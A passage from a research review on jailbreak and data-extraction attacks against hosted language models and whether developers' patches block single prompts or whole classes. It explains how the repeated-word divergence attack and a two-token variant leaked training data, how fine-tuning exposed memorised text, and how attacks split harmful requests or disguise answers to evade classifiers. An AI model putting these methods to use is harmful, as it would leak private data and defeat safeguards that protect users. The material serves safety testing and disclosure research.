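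*JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of many jailbreaks, tested attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all but one of the attacks became less effective over time. The researchers requested the model by a general name that OpenAI reassigned to newer versions, so much of the decline probably came from the change of versions. But success rates kept changing slightly after the switch to the January 2024 version, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI was still updating it. Such small changes could also be random. To find out, a tester needs to run the attack several times on the same day and see how much the rate varies when nothing has changed.

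Few studies of changing models report that kind of variation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they also checked how often one version's answer changed when the same question was repeated, and reported 2.8% and 7.0%. The differences between versions were far larger. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also answered sensitive questions less often.

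Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, so their results show how much else changes when a developer replaces a model, but not that either version changed after its release. The average length of GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions fell from 638 characters to four because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step. Many jailbreaks depend on a model following unusual instructions, so a version that follows instructions less well might resist some of them by accident. A researcher who sees only that an old prompt has stopped working can't tell such an accident from a deliberate patch.

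Model names without dates are riskier still, because the provider can point them at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same undated name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

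### Old prompts and newly generated ones

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a falling success rate can mislead. Takemoto tested old and new attacks on three snapshots of GPT-3.5. The old attacks were hand-written prompts that other researchers had collected online. Takemoto tried 24 of them on each of 390 forbidden questions and counted a success if any of the 24 worked. The success rate was 77.2% on the March 2023 snapshot, 66.1% on June's and 51.3% on November's.

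The new attack was a program that reworded each question anew for each snapshot, with up to 25 attempts. Its success rate stayed above 80% on all three snapshots. Testing only the old prompts would have made the November model look considerably safer than the March one, but the new attack showed no such improvement. These results don't show whether a variant of a patched attack also gets through, because Takemoto's program didn't start from the old prompts.

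OpenAI probably made its changes in the models themselves or in filters specific to each version. All three snapshots were available when Takemoto ran the tests. If OpenAI had placed one new filter in front of all of them, the old prompts should have failed about equally on each, but they worked much better on the March snapshot.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the study that had collected the hand-written prompts, tested the same three snapshots. The prompts from the main online communities did about equally well on the March and June versions. On the November version, about 71% of them had success rates below 10%, including the prompts that had previously worked best. The rate for questions sent without a jailbreak barely changed across the snapshots, which suggests that OpenAI had targeted jailbreaks specifically rather than making the model refuse more often in general.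 Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Both studies found that the old prompts had weakened, but Takemoto's rates are much higher, partly because a question counted as a success if any one of 24 prompts worked. Many of the questions also didn't need a jailbreak prompt. When Takemoto sent each unaltered question to the November snapshot up to 25 times, the model answered 34.4% of them, including 96.7% of those about political lobbying. The hand-written prompts raised the overall rate by only about 17 points above that 34.4%. On a second set of 50 requests, all for help with harmful acts, the old prompts succeeded on 8% and the new attack on 80%.

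The 80% success rate depends on Takemoto's judge, which was GPT-3.5 itself. Takemoto warns that repeated rewording can change a question's meaning, so a program that keeps softening a question may end up asking something harmless. Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of this attack on their three small models. The keyword rule counted 132 successes in 150 cases, but the stricter judge counted only 34, nearly all of them on Vicuna. The true rate on GPT-3.5 may therefore have been well below 80%. The comparison between snapshots is more reliable than the rate, because Takemoto used the same judge for all three.

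### Attacks that never worked well

An attack with a low success rate in a later test may have had a low rate from the start. The suffix attack succeeded on only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2 in 2023, before Anthropic could have responded to the published paper. If a reviewer had tried it on Claude 2 a year later and it had failed, that would not have shown that Anthropic had patched it.

Zou and colleagues attributed the large differences between companies to how Vicuna was trained. Its makers had used answers collected from ChatGPT, so in some ways it was a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The team proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the attack would then work better on the originals. They also noticed that Claude's chat interface had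 a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. Anthropic's programming interface had no such filter, so two people testing the attack on the same day could have got different results depending on which interface they used.

A later paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade and colleagues, 2024), tested suffixes from the same search method on other open-weight models and found that they often failed to transfer. Failure was especially common between models trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained for safety only on examples of good answers were extremely easy to attack. When the team ran the search directly on models trained on comparisons, many runs ended after 24 hours without a suffix that worked on even one of the requests used in the search. On one version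 of Llama 2, this happened in two of three runs.

These results make the 4% success rate against GPT-4 in JailbreakBench hard to interpret. The January 2024 snapshot may have contained a defence against suffixes, or suffixes found on Vicuna may never have worked well on GPT-4. Nobody had measured those suffixes on an earlier GPT-4, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 4%. Transfer rates also depend on the length of the search, so two teams that stop at different points can report different rates for the same method. Zou and colleagues found that success on commercial models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, apparently because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the models used to find it.

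### Attacks that still worked

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 attacks from papers posted between October 2023 and December 2025, and found that success rates were not usually lower than in the original papers. If developers routinely fixed published attacks, the rates should usually have been lower. The researchers reproduced the attacks with a system they built, in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper, write code for the attack and check the code against the paper's description. They matched the original requests, model and judge as closely as they could.

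The reproduced success rate differed from the published one by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ignoring direction. Fourteen attacks did better than in the original paper, fourteen did worse and two matched it, and the average difference was close to zero when direction was counted. One of the oldest attacks, from October 2023, had a published rate of 62% on GPT-4 and a reproduced rate of 64%.

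All 30 comparisons used commercial models that companies host and can change: 19 used GPT-4o, nine GPT-4, one GPT-4.1 and one Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Good agreement would have been much less surprising on open-weight models, which stay the same, so the result is evidence that many published attacks keep working on the models they were designed for.

The results are weaker evidence about patches to particular prompts. The system rebuilt each method and generated its own prompts, so a developer could have blocked every prompt printed in the original papers without affecting the results much. The suffix attack was not among the 30, because the system doesn't handle attacks that need access to a model's parameters. The results table also lists the models without snapshot dates, so readers can't check whether each attack was run on the same version as before.

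The procedure also favoured high rates. When a reproduced attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, the system made an extra attempt to find and fix errors in its code, but it did not do this when a rate came out too high. The extra attempts were made for six attacks and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Undoing those repairs would lower the average over all 30 attacks by only about two points, so the conclusion still holds. Some reproductions also had higher success rates than the originals. The largest gain, 20 points, came partly from retrying failed responses more thoroughly.

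A separate experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that an attack may also fail because a reviewer rebuilt it from an incomplete description, and the reviewer may then wrongly blame a patch. They reproduced five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original team's code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one complicated attack, the code made a difference of nearly 49 percentage points. The five attacks were not a random sample, and some were included because they had shown unusually large gains.

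Newer models resisted the same attacks better. With the same requests and judge, the 30 attacks succeeded on average 78.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But six of the attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, while another succeeded 94% of the time, so a researcher who retested only one attack could greatly overestimate or underestimate how much OpenAI's models had improved.

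The newest version of a model is not always the hardest to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three of Anthropic's models using two kinds of attack. Success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the most recent. A single persuasive message, with no further search, worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 0.42% of the time on Fable 5. If a provider had moved users from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 between a paper's submission and its review, a reviewer might have found that the attack worked better than the paper reported.

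### What low rates leave open

These rates for Anthropic's models are far below the 86.6% of 2023, but the two studies measured success differently. The 2026 study divided successes by the number of attempts, and required at least four of five judges to agree that a response was harmful. The 2023 study, by Zou and colleagues, divided successes by the number of requests and allowed up to four attempts at each. Chouldechova and colleagues call such comparisons apples-to-oranges.

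A low success rate per attempt can also become a high success rate per request if the attacker can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer can limit this risk by noticing the failed attempts and closing the account.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal here. If five requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 95 always fail, the success rate is 5% whether each request is tried once or ten times. If half the requests instead have a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none, the average for a single attempt is still 5%, but ten attempts succeed on about 33% of requests. Because the single-attempt average is the same in both cases, testers who want to know how often repeated attempts would succeed have to repeat each request and report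 its results separately.

The retest of JailbreakBench's prompts can't show whether a prompt that failed once would work after repeated tries. Chao and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely word at every step, so repeating a prompt would usually have produced nearly the same answer. Chat products give more varied responses, so an ordinary user who repeats a prompt might eventually get one that the test missed.

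A rate of zero also leaves room for doubt. Suppose a reviewer tries a patched attack 100 times and it fails every time. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If an attack fails on all 100 test requests, a reviewer can rule out success rates above about 3% by the usual statistical standard, but not lower ones. An attack with a 3% success rate would still have about a 26% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. The popular hand-written prompt that scored zero on 100 requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have had a success rate of 1% or 2% over a larger set of similar requests.

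As a rule of thumb, if an attack fails in every trial, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of trials. To rule out a success rate above 0.1%, a reviewer would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and the provider would have to leave the system unchanged during those trials.

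## Whether a patch stops one prompt or a whole class of attacks

When a prompt stops working, an attacker can reword it, develop a new attack of the same kind, or try the old one on another company's model. Some patches stop both the reported prompt and most rewordings of it, but others are soon out of date. OpenAI's first known filter against the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT missed a simple variant, which Dropbox engineers found within six weeks of the attack's publication.

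### What each kind of patch should cover

The narrowest patch blocks known text. A filter that matches a distinctive piece of the reported prompt should stop copies of it, even those with a different harmful request inserted, but it should miss a paraphrase or a translation. It rarely blocks harmless requests, because few people type the same text by chance. Filtering for a pattern can cover more variants. Chao and colleagues, for example, tried a filter for improbable text against suffixes. But a filter like that could block harmless text that looks odd, such as an error log.

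Wrongly blocked requests also add up across patches. If a developer adds one filter for each of ten reported attacks, and each filter wrongly blocks a different 0.05% of harmless requests, together they block one harmless request in 200.

Retraining a safety classifier should cover more rewordings, because the classifier learns from examples and doesn't need an exact match. A classifier that checks only requests should still miss a harmful request split into innocent-looking pieces, and one that checks only responses should miss an answer in code words. Wrongly blocked requests come mostly from people with legitimate reasons to ask about related subjects, such as chemistry students and security engineers. The developer can reduce these errors by raising the threshold for blocking an exchange, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

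Further training protects the model on every interface, including those a filter doesn't cover. It should stop variants that resemble the training examples, but not ones that put the model in a situation unlike any of them. It also causes unnecessary refusals, which the developer can't reverse as quickly as it can switch off a filter.

When a developer removes an interface feature, every attack that needs it stops working, however the attacker words the prompt, while other attacks are unaffected. The removal doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests, but people who used the feature for legitimate work lose it.

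The range of attacks a patch stops is hardest to predict when the developer replaces the model. The new model may lack the old weakness, still have it or have new ones, and it may refuse more or fewer harmless requests.

### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, while working on another project, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely when a prompt involved repeating a word. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post by Nasr's team, the researchers understood what they had found only on 31 July, when they matched long passages of the output to a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and waited the 90 days standard in software security before publishing on 28 November.

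*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that $200 worth of queries to GPT-3.5 produced more than 10,000 different passages that the model had memorised. The team asked the model to repeat a single word indefinitely. It did so several hundred times, then began to produce unrelated text, a change the researchers call divergence. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied exactly from training data, including real people's contact details. The team's explanation is that the repetition made the model fall back on its first round of training, in which it had learned only to continue text.

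OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the team compared the output with nine terabytes of text from the internet. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) exactly matched that text. This undercounts the leaks, since the nine terabytes can't include everything OpenAI used. When the team used an older method, prompting the same model with random snippets of text, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to memorised passages. A tester who relied on that method would have concluded that the model hardly leaked.

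OpenAI responded with a filter that blocked prompts containing one token repeated many times. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account of Dropbox's research, dates the filter to around the paper's release and shows it rejecting a prompt on 4 January 2024. Journalists had already found that the published attack no longer worked. According to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused when the outlet tried it. Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* also reports failed attempts and adds that it was unclear whether OpenAI had addressed the underlying issues. Testing the paper's prompts couldn't have settled that, because they would fail after either a narrow patch or a broad one.

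Dropbox's engineers answered part of this question in January 2024, when they found, partly by chance, that repeating a two-token phrase got past the filter. On 8 January GPT-3.5 responded with text from a software manual, and on 9 January GPT-4 responded with a passage from the Book of Genesis. Dropbox used OpenAI's models in its products and had been studying repetition since April 2023, when it found that repeated characters could make the models ignore their instructions.

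These few outputs don't show that an attacker could still extract data on the original scale. The Genesis passage didn't appear every time, and the Bible is so common online that a model might recite parts of it without any attack. Breitenbach and Wood answer that GPT-4 didn't reproduce this version when they asked for the verses directly. The manual is better evidence, because four stretches of the output matched its text, one of them 43 tokens long. Both results show that the filter didn't block every prompt that could exploit the weakness.

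Dropbox reported the variant to OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter also blocked repeated phrases. OpenAI could evidently broaden the filter within days once someone showed the company what else to block.

Nasr's team had warned of such gaps on the day it published. In its post, the team distinguished an exploit, a particular attack, from a vulnerability, the flaw that makes the attack possible. For example, some websites build database commands directly from what visitors type. A firewall can reject any input containing one dangerous command, but attackers can get the same result with another, so the lasting fix is to change how the site builds its commands. The team considered a filter for repeated words similar to the firewall, because ChatGPT would still contain memorised text and other prompts might still make it diverge.

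### What the 2025 version added

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) revised the paper for the ICLR conference as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, raising the number of passages extracted for $200 to 27,171. They say OpenAI has patched the attack but the general problem of divergence remains.

The team also attacked the models through fine-tuning, a service that lets OpenAI's customers train a private version of a model on their own examples. They used 1,000 examples to train GPT-3.5 to continue a text instead of answering it. Afterwards, 16.9% of the tokens it produced in response to random snippets belonged to memorised passages, up from 0.08% before fine-tuning. For GPT-4, the share rose from 0.60% to 11.4%. The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, although the team needed special access from OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4. The prompts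 contained no repetition, so neither version of OpenAI's filter would have blocked them. The team thinks OpenAI couldn't easily stop this attack without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

One experiment connects the two attacks. The team left some of the passages extracted by the repeated-word attack out of the fine-tuning examples, then prompted the fine-tuned models with the beginnings of those passages. The models continued more than 75% of them correctly for 50 tokens. Fine-tuning had given access to the same memorised text by another route, which a filter on prompts does not block.

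The evidence about divergence is weaker. All 12 open-weight models that the team tested diverged when asked to repeat a word, but they almost never produced training data. The rate was under 0.14% for the largest version of LLaMA and lower for two smaller models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 responses, but the team recovered parts of only 23 training documents from them, at a cost of $113. The attack did not work on GPT-4, although Dropbox's variant did. Attackers can make many models diverge, but large leaks through divergence are documented only for GPT-3.5.

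Nasr and colleagues developed both attacks in late 2023 and early 2024 and state that the attacks worked on the versions of ChatGPT deployed then. The 2025 paper presents no repetition attack that got past OpenAI's broader filter, so its statement that divergence remains a problem is based on other models and on the lack of any known remedy.

### Blocking variants after one example

OpenAI's first filter was too narrow, but a developer can do better with just as little information. In 2024, Peng and colleagues measured how much better, using six kinds of jailbreak that included requests in cipher, requests hidden inside a writing or programming task, and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. For each kind, the defender saw as few as one successful example. In a step the researchers call proliferation, a language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations that used the same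 approach to make various harmful requests.

They tried five ways of using the imitations:

- writing text patterns for a filter to match
- fine-tuning a classifier that checks each prompt
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the existing classifier the most similar known attacks each time it checks a prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the end of each user's prompt

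The researchers tested each defence on new attacks of the same six kinds and on altered versions, such as a request in a cipher that was new to the defence.

The fine-tuned classifier did best. After one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks like those it had seen and by 93.6% for altered versions. Text patterns also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the classifier did. Across familiar and altered attacks, the success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of imitations.

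All five defences increased refusals of harmless requests, and the fine-tuned classifier increased them least. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because the researchers trained it using queries from the same collection of real user queries they used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

The experiment shows that one report can be enough to block many variants, but the variants were easier to block than those a developer would face. Peng and colleagues chose them in advance, so nobody studied the patched system and designed an attack to defeat it. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to bypass it. Every variant also belonged to one of the six kinds of attack that the defence had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the defence would catch a seventh kind.

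### Anthropic's classifiers against new attacks

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples that follow written rules about allowed and forbidden subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak against the first generation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

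Further testing exposed two classes of attack that the first generation of classifiers missed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call them reconstruction and output obfuscation. In the first, the attacker scatters a harmful request through innocent material and has the model reassemble it. In the second, the model disguises its answer, for example by using harmless names for dangerous substances. Both exploited a system in which one classifier checked only the request and another checked only the response. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that checks the response together with the request, and later added screening that takes less compute, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the more compute-intensive classifier.

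Paid testers tried to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
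|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and response checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Response checked together with request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheap classifier screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Anthropic reports this as finding no universal jailbreak, but the same paper earlier defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The single high-risk attack got answers to at least six of the eight, so it appears to meet that definition.

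The number of vulnerabilities is also small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities are found independently, a system no better than the first would still have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three later systems combined, which had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. Checking the request and response together fairly clearly helped, but it isn't clear that the final system is more secure than the two before it.

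The results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the paid programme found no attack that got the third system to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system might also fail against people with those skills.

Attacks that get past a patch may be less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer, using difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without either attack, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A patch is therefore still useful if the only attacks it leaves make the answers much worse, even if those attacks count as successes. But the researchers worry that the gap between 49% and 32.3% means attackers can probably find variants that reduce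 accuracy less.

Anthropic improved protection against two whole classes of attack without blocking more harmless requests. It reports that the final system refused 0.05% of a month's real traffic, 87% below the original classifiers' 0.38%. In the paper's comparison of systems, the older design refused 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third.

### Known techniques on four leading models

Anthropic's result concerns one company's system and one area of risk. FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models, published on 29 July 2026, covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the testers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software that recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts in total. A developer that had blocked only the published prompts would do badly in such a test, because the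 software keeps producing new combinations.

The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the two models that cost less than $300 to break. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with estimated costs above $14,000, resisted every attack in the test.

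FAR.AI says that for some models, an expert increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also excluded some attacks from the test. A model with no universal jailbreak may still answer some harmful requests, as Fable 5 occasionally did in the red-team study of Anthropic's models.

The leaderboard supports part of each side's case. Two companies' defences hold up against new combinations of known techniques, which the 2023 suffix paper gave little reason to expect, but the same techniques still work on two other leading models. FAR.AI had helped test versions of Anthropic's classifiers, according to the acknowledgements in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic may therefore have patched some of these techniques after learning of them from the people who later ran the comparison. That would be a good reason for Fable 5 to do well, but it would make the test less independent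 of the patches.

UK AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated testing. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance in FAR.AI's test may have come from these outer safeguards. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Sol refused 59% of requests, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, and its safety overview says Astra is also better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The two percentages don't separate attacks OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse from attacks that were new to the model.

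### Testing what a patch has fixed

Researchers can learn more about a patch by running four tests than by retrying the reported prompt.

| What the tester tries | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt | The patch is missing or incomplete on this system | The patch covers this prompt, or something else about the system has changed |
| A reworded version | The patch depends on the wording | The patch covers close variants, but a new attack may still succeed |
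| A freshly developed attack of the same kind | The weakness remains; the added effort shows how much the patch achieved | The developer may have blocked the class, or the testers may have lacked skill or time |
| The original attack on another model | That model needs a patch too, but the result is no evidence about the first one | The other model has a defence or never had the weakness |

A reworded version is informative only if it worked before the patch. Otherwise its failure may just mean that the rewording was poor. Researchers can write several variants when they discover the attack, test them immediately, and keep the results. If the developer has already patched the model, researchers can check the variants on an older snapshot or on an open-weight model with the same weakness. They should also hold some working variants back from the first report, as Nasr's team held back passages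 from fine-tuning, and give them to the developer after the retest. A developer that has all the variants from the start can block each one separately and appear to have blocked the class. If the attack is dangerous, though, holding anything back may leave users exposed, so it would be better to report everything and pay someone else to develop new variants.

For the newly developed attack, the testers need to record effort as well as success. Suppose a team needed 200 queries to find a working attack before the patch and needs 20,000 afterwards. The weakness is still there, but finding a way to exploit it now takes a hundred times as many queries, which gives the developer many more chances to notice. If the team needs only 250 queries, the patch has done little beyond stopping the old prompt. The comparison is fair only if the testers have similar skill and tools both times. They also have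 to count failed searches, since reporting only the quickest success would make the attack look too easy.

Each test should include harmless requests that resemble the attack. For the repeated-word filter, these might be spreadsheets or song lyrics that repeat the same word many times. A patch that stops every variant of the attack by rejecting all such text also blocks ordinary users' requests, and the attack's success rate alone wouldn't show this.

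Testers may also want to know which layer stopped the attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable. If an attack worked on Mythos but failed on Fable, a tester with access to both could conclude that the additional safeguards blocked it and the model itself was still vulnerable.

Developers already run some of these tests. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods (the first test in the table) and then had its latest automated attackers look for new ones (the third). Separate results for the two tests would be the most useful addition for outsiders. If a model stopped all the old jailbreaks but far fewer of the new ones, its earlier patches were probably fitted too closely to the reported jailbreaks.

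### How widely to draw a class

A critic who defines a weakness broadly enough can always say that a patch has failed to fix it. The repeated-word attack belongs to several increasingly broad classes: prompts that repeat one token, prompts that repeat any phrase, prompts that make a model diverge, and all methods of extracting memorised text. OpenAI had blocked the first class by early January 2024 and extended the filter to the second by the end of the month. No filter could block all of the last class, because someone might always find a new method as long as the model contains memorised text. Developers can make the opposite mistake and define the weakness so narrowly that every patch counts as complete.

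Anyone who claims that a class of attacks has survived a patch should name the mechanism those attacks share and predict, before testing, which variants will work. In a 2023 post, Nasr's team warned that people might exploit the same vulnerabilities with attacks that look nothing like the published one. This warning is plausible but doesn't meet the standard, because no failed attack could prove it wrong.

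The team's claim about memorisation does meet it. If training a model to hold conversations only hides the memorised text, then undoing that training by any method should bring the text back. Fine-tuning undid it, and the models reproduced most of the passages that the earlier attack had found. If the fine-tuned models had reproduced no memorised text, that would have been strong evidence against the claim.

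The mechanism behind divergence is much less clear. Repeating some words produced more than 164 times as much memorised text as repeating others, and Nasr and colleagues leave open why divergence happens. Without an explanation, nobody can predict which prompts or models will leak training data. Dropbox's variant was so similar to the original that most people would have put it in the same class before seeing the result, so it is good evidence against the first filter but poor evidence that every form of divergence leaks training data.

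Anthropic's two classes of attack are a better model. Cunningham and colleagues attributed both to the classifiers checking requests and responses separately. If that diagnosis was right, checking them together should have made successful attacks rarer, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities did fall by about half. The remaining vulnerabilities could be cases of the same flaw that the new classifier missed, or they could exploit something else. The paper's totals don't separate the two. Sorting the surviving attacks by mechanism would show how much of each class the patch covered.

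A developer that says it has blocked a class of attacks should also have to make predictions. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, lists popular jailbreak techniques and combinations of them that a leading model should withstand. If a company says its model meets the standard and a tester then breaks the model with a listed combination, the company can't reply that the attack belonged to a different class.

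## When to tell the developer and when to publish

If researchers report an attack as soon as they find it, the developer can protect users sooner but may patch the model before the researchers have finished testing. If they finish testing first, they have better evidence to show reviewers, but anyone else who finds the attack can use it in the meantime. Software security researchers worked out a compromise for a similar problem decades ago, and many AI researchers now follow it, although it wasn't designed for hosted models.

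### The compromise in software security

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it immediately, which warns users but also tells attackers about it before anyone can fix it. Or they can tell only the vendor and wait, but a slow vendor may leave the flaw open for years. Coordinated disclosure combines the two. The researcher tells the vendor privately and keeps quiet during an embargo while the vendor prepares a fix. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes, even if the fix isn't ready.

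Researchers commonly wait 90 days after telling the developer about an attack before they publish it, as Nasr's team did with the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT. A fixed date gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw quickly and lets the researchers publish without the developer's permission.

A third party can also coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It helps the affected vendors arrange fixes and publishes advisories afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call coordinated disclosure a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors and want AI companies to adopt it.

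Publishing is useful even after the vendor has released a patch. The patch protects only the customers who install it, and customers can learn from an advisory that they need to.

### What differs for hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch it for all users at once. Users don't have to install anything, so they need an advisory less, and publication may be safe long before 90 days have passed. But it is hard for researchers to know when it is safe, because an AI developer can change a filter without telling anyone, whereas a software vendor usually releases a new version that they can compare with the old one.

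After Barton-Cooper reported his jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, the company's Grok models became much more resistant to it, but he couldn't confirm that the company had acted on his report. It might have improved its safeguards for other reasons.

The same attack can work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried in September 2025. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found that organisations receiving reports don't pass them on by default, so the person who found the flaw has to contact every affected company, usually with a different form for each. Several leading developers have agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how often they do.

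A deadline also works best when the vendor can fully fix the flaw. An AI developer may have blocked the reported prompt by day 90 while its model is still vulnerable to variants. In that case, waiting longer may not make publication any safer.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly as flaws that have a specific, feasible technical fix. It classes most weaknesses in safeguards as behavioural flaws, but it counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, even though developers such as Anthropic doubt that anyone can prevent them all. This exception is reasonable, because a developer who knows about a dangerous jailbreak can at least make it harder to use, but it means that advance notice depends more on a flaw's severity than on whether a full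 fix exists.

For open-weight models, an embargo can protect only future releases, since the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### Five choices

The researchers can publish immediately, without telling the developer first. Every affected company then learns of the attack at the same time, and other researchers can test it before anyone patches it. This does little harm if the attack only makes a model swear or repeat facts that anyone could find with a search engine. But if the jailbreak is dangerous, criminals can use the published prompt until each company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this unsafe, but report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X anyway. Longpre and colleagues think people do this partly because reporting channels are hard to find.

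Giving the developer a few days' or weeks' notice removes much of this danger if the company acts quickly. OpenAI broadened its repeated-word filter within five days of hearing from Dropbox. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026) tested attacks on three companies' hidden reasoning in early July 2026 and reported them. By August, they could no longer reproduce their main results because the companies had responded.

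But a company given only a week is more likely to block the reported text than to retrain a classifier and check how many harmless requests it now rejects. A short deadline may therefore lead to a narrow patch that a variant can get past. A short deadline also works badly when several companies are affected and one takes two weeks to reply.

A fixed embargo lets the researcher and the developer plan. The "Time Bandit" jailbreak of ChatGPT went through CERT/CC, which notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its notice 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. CERT/CC reports in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) that its staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed their prompt for breaking its usage policies but then answered it.

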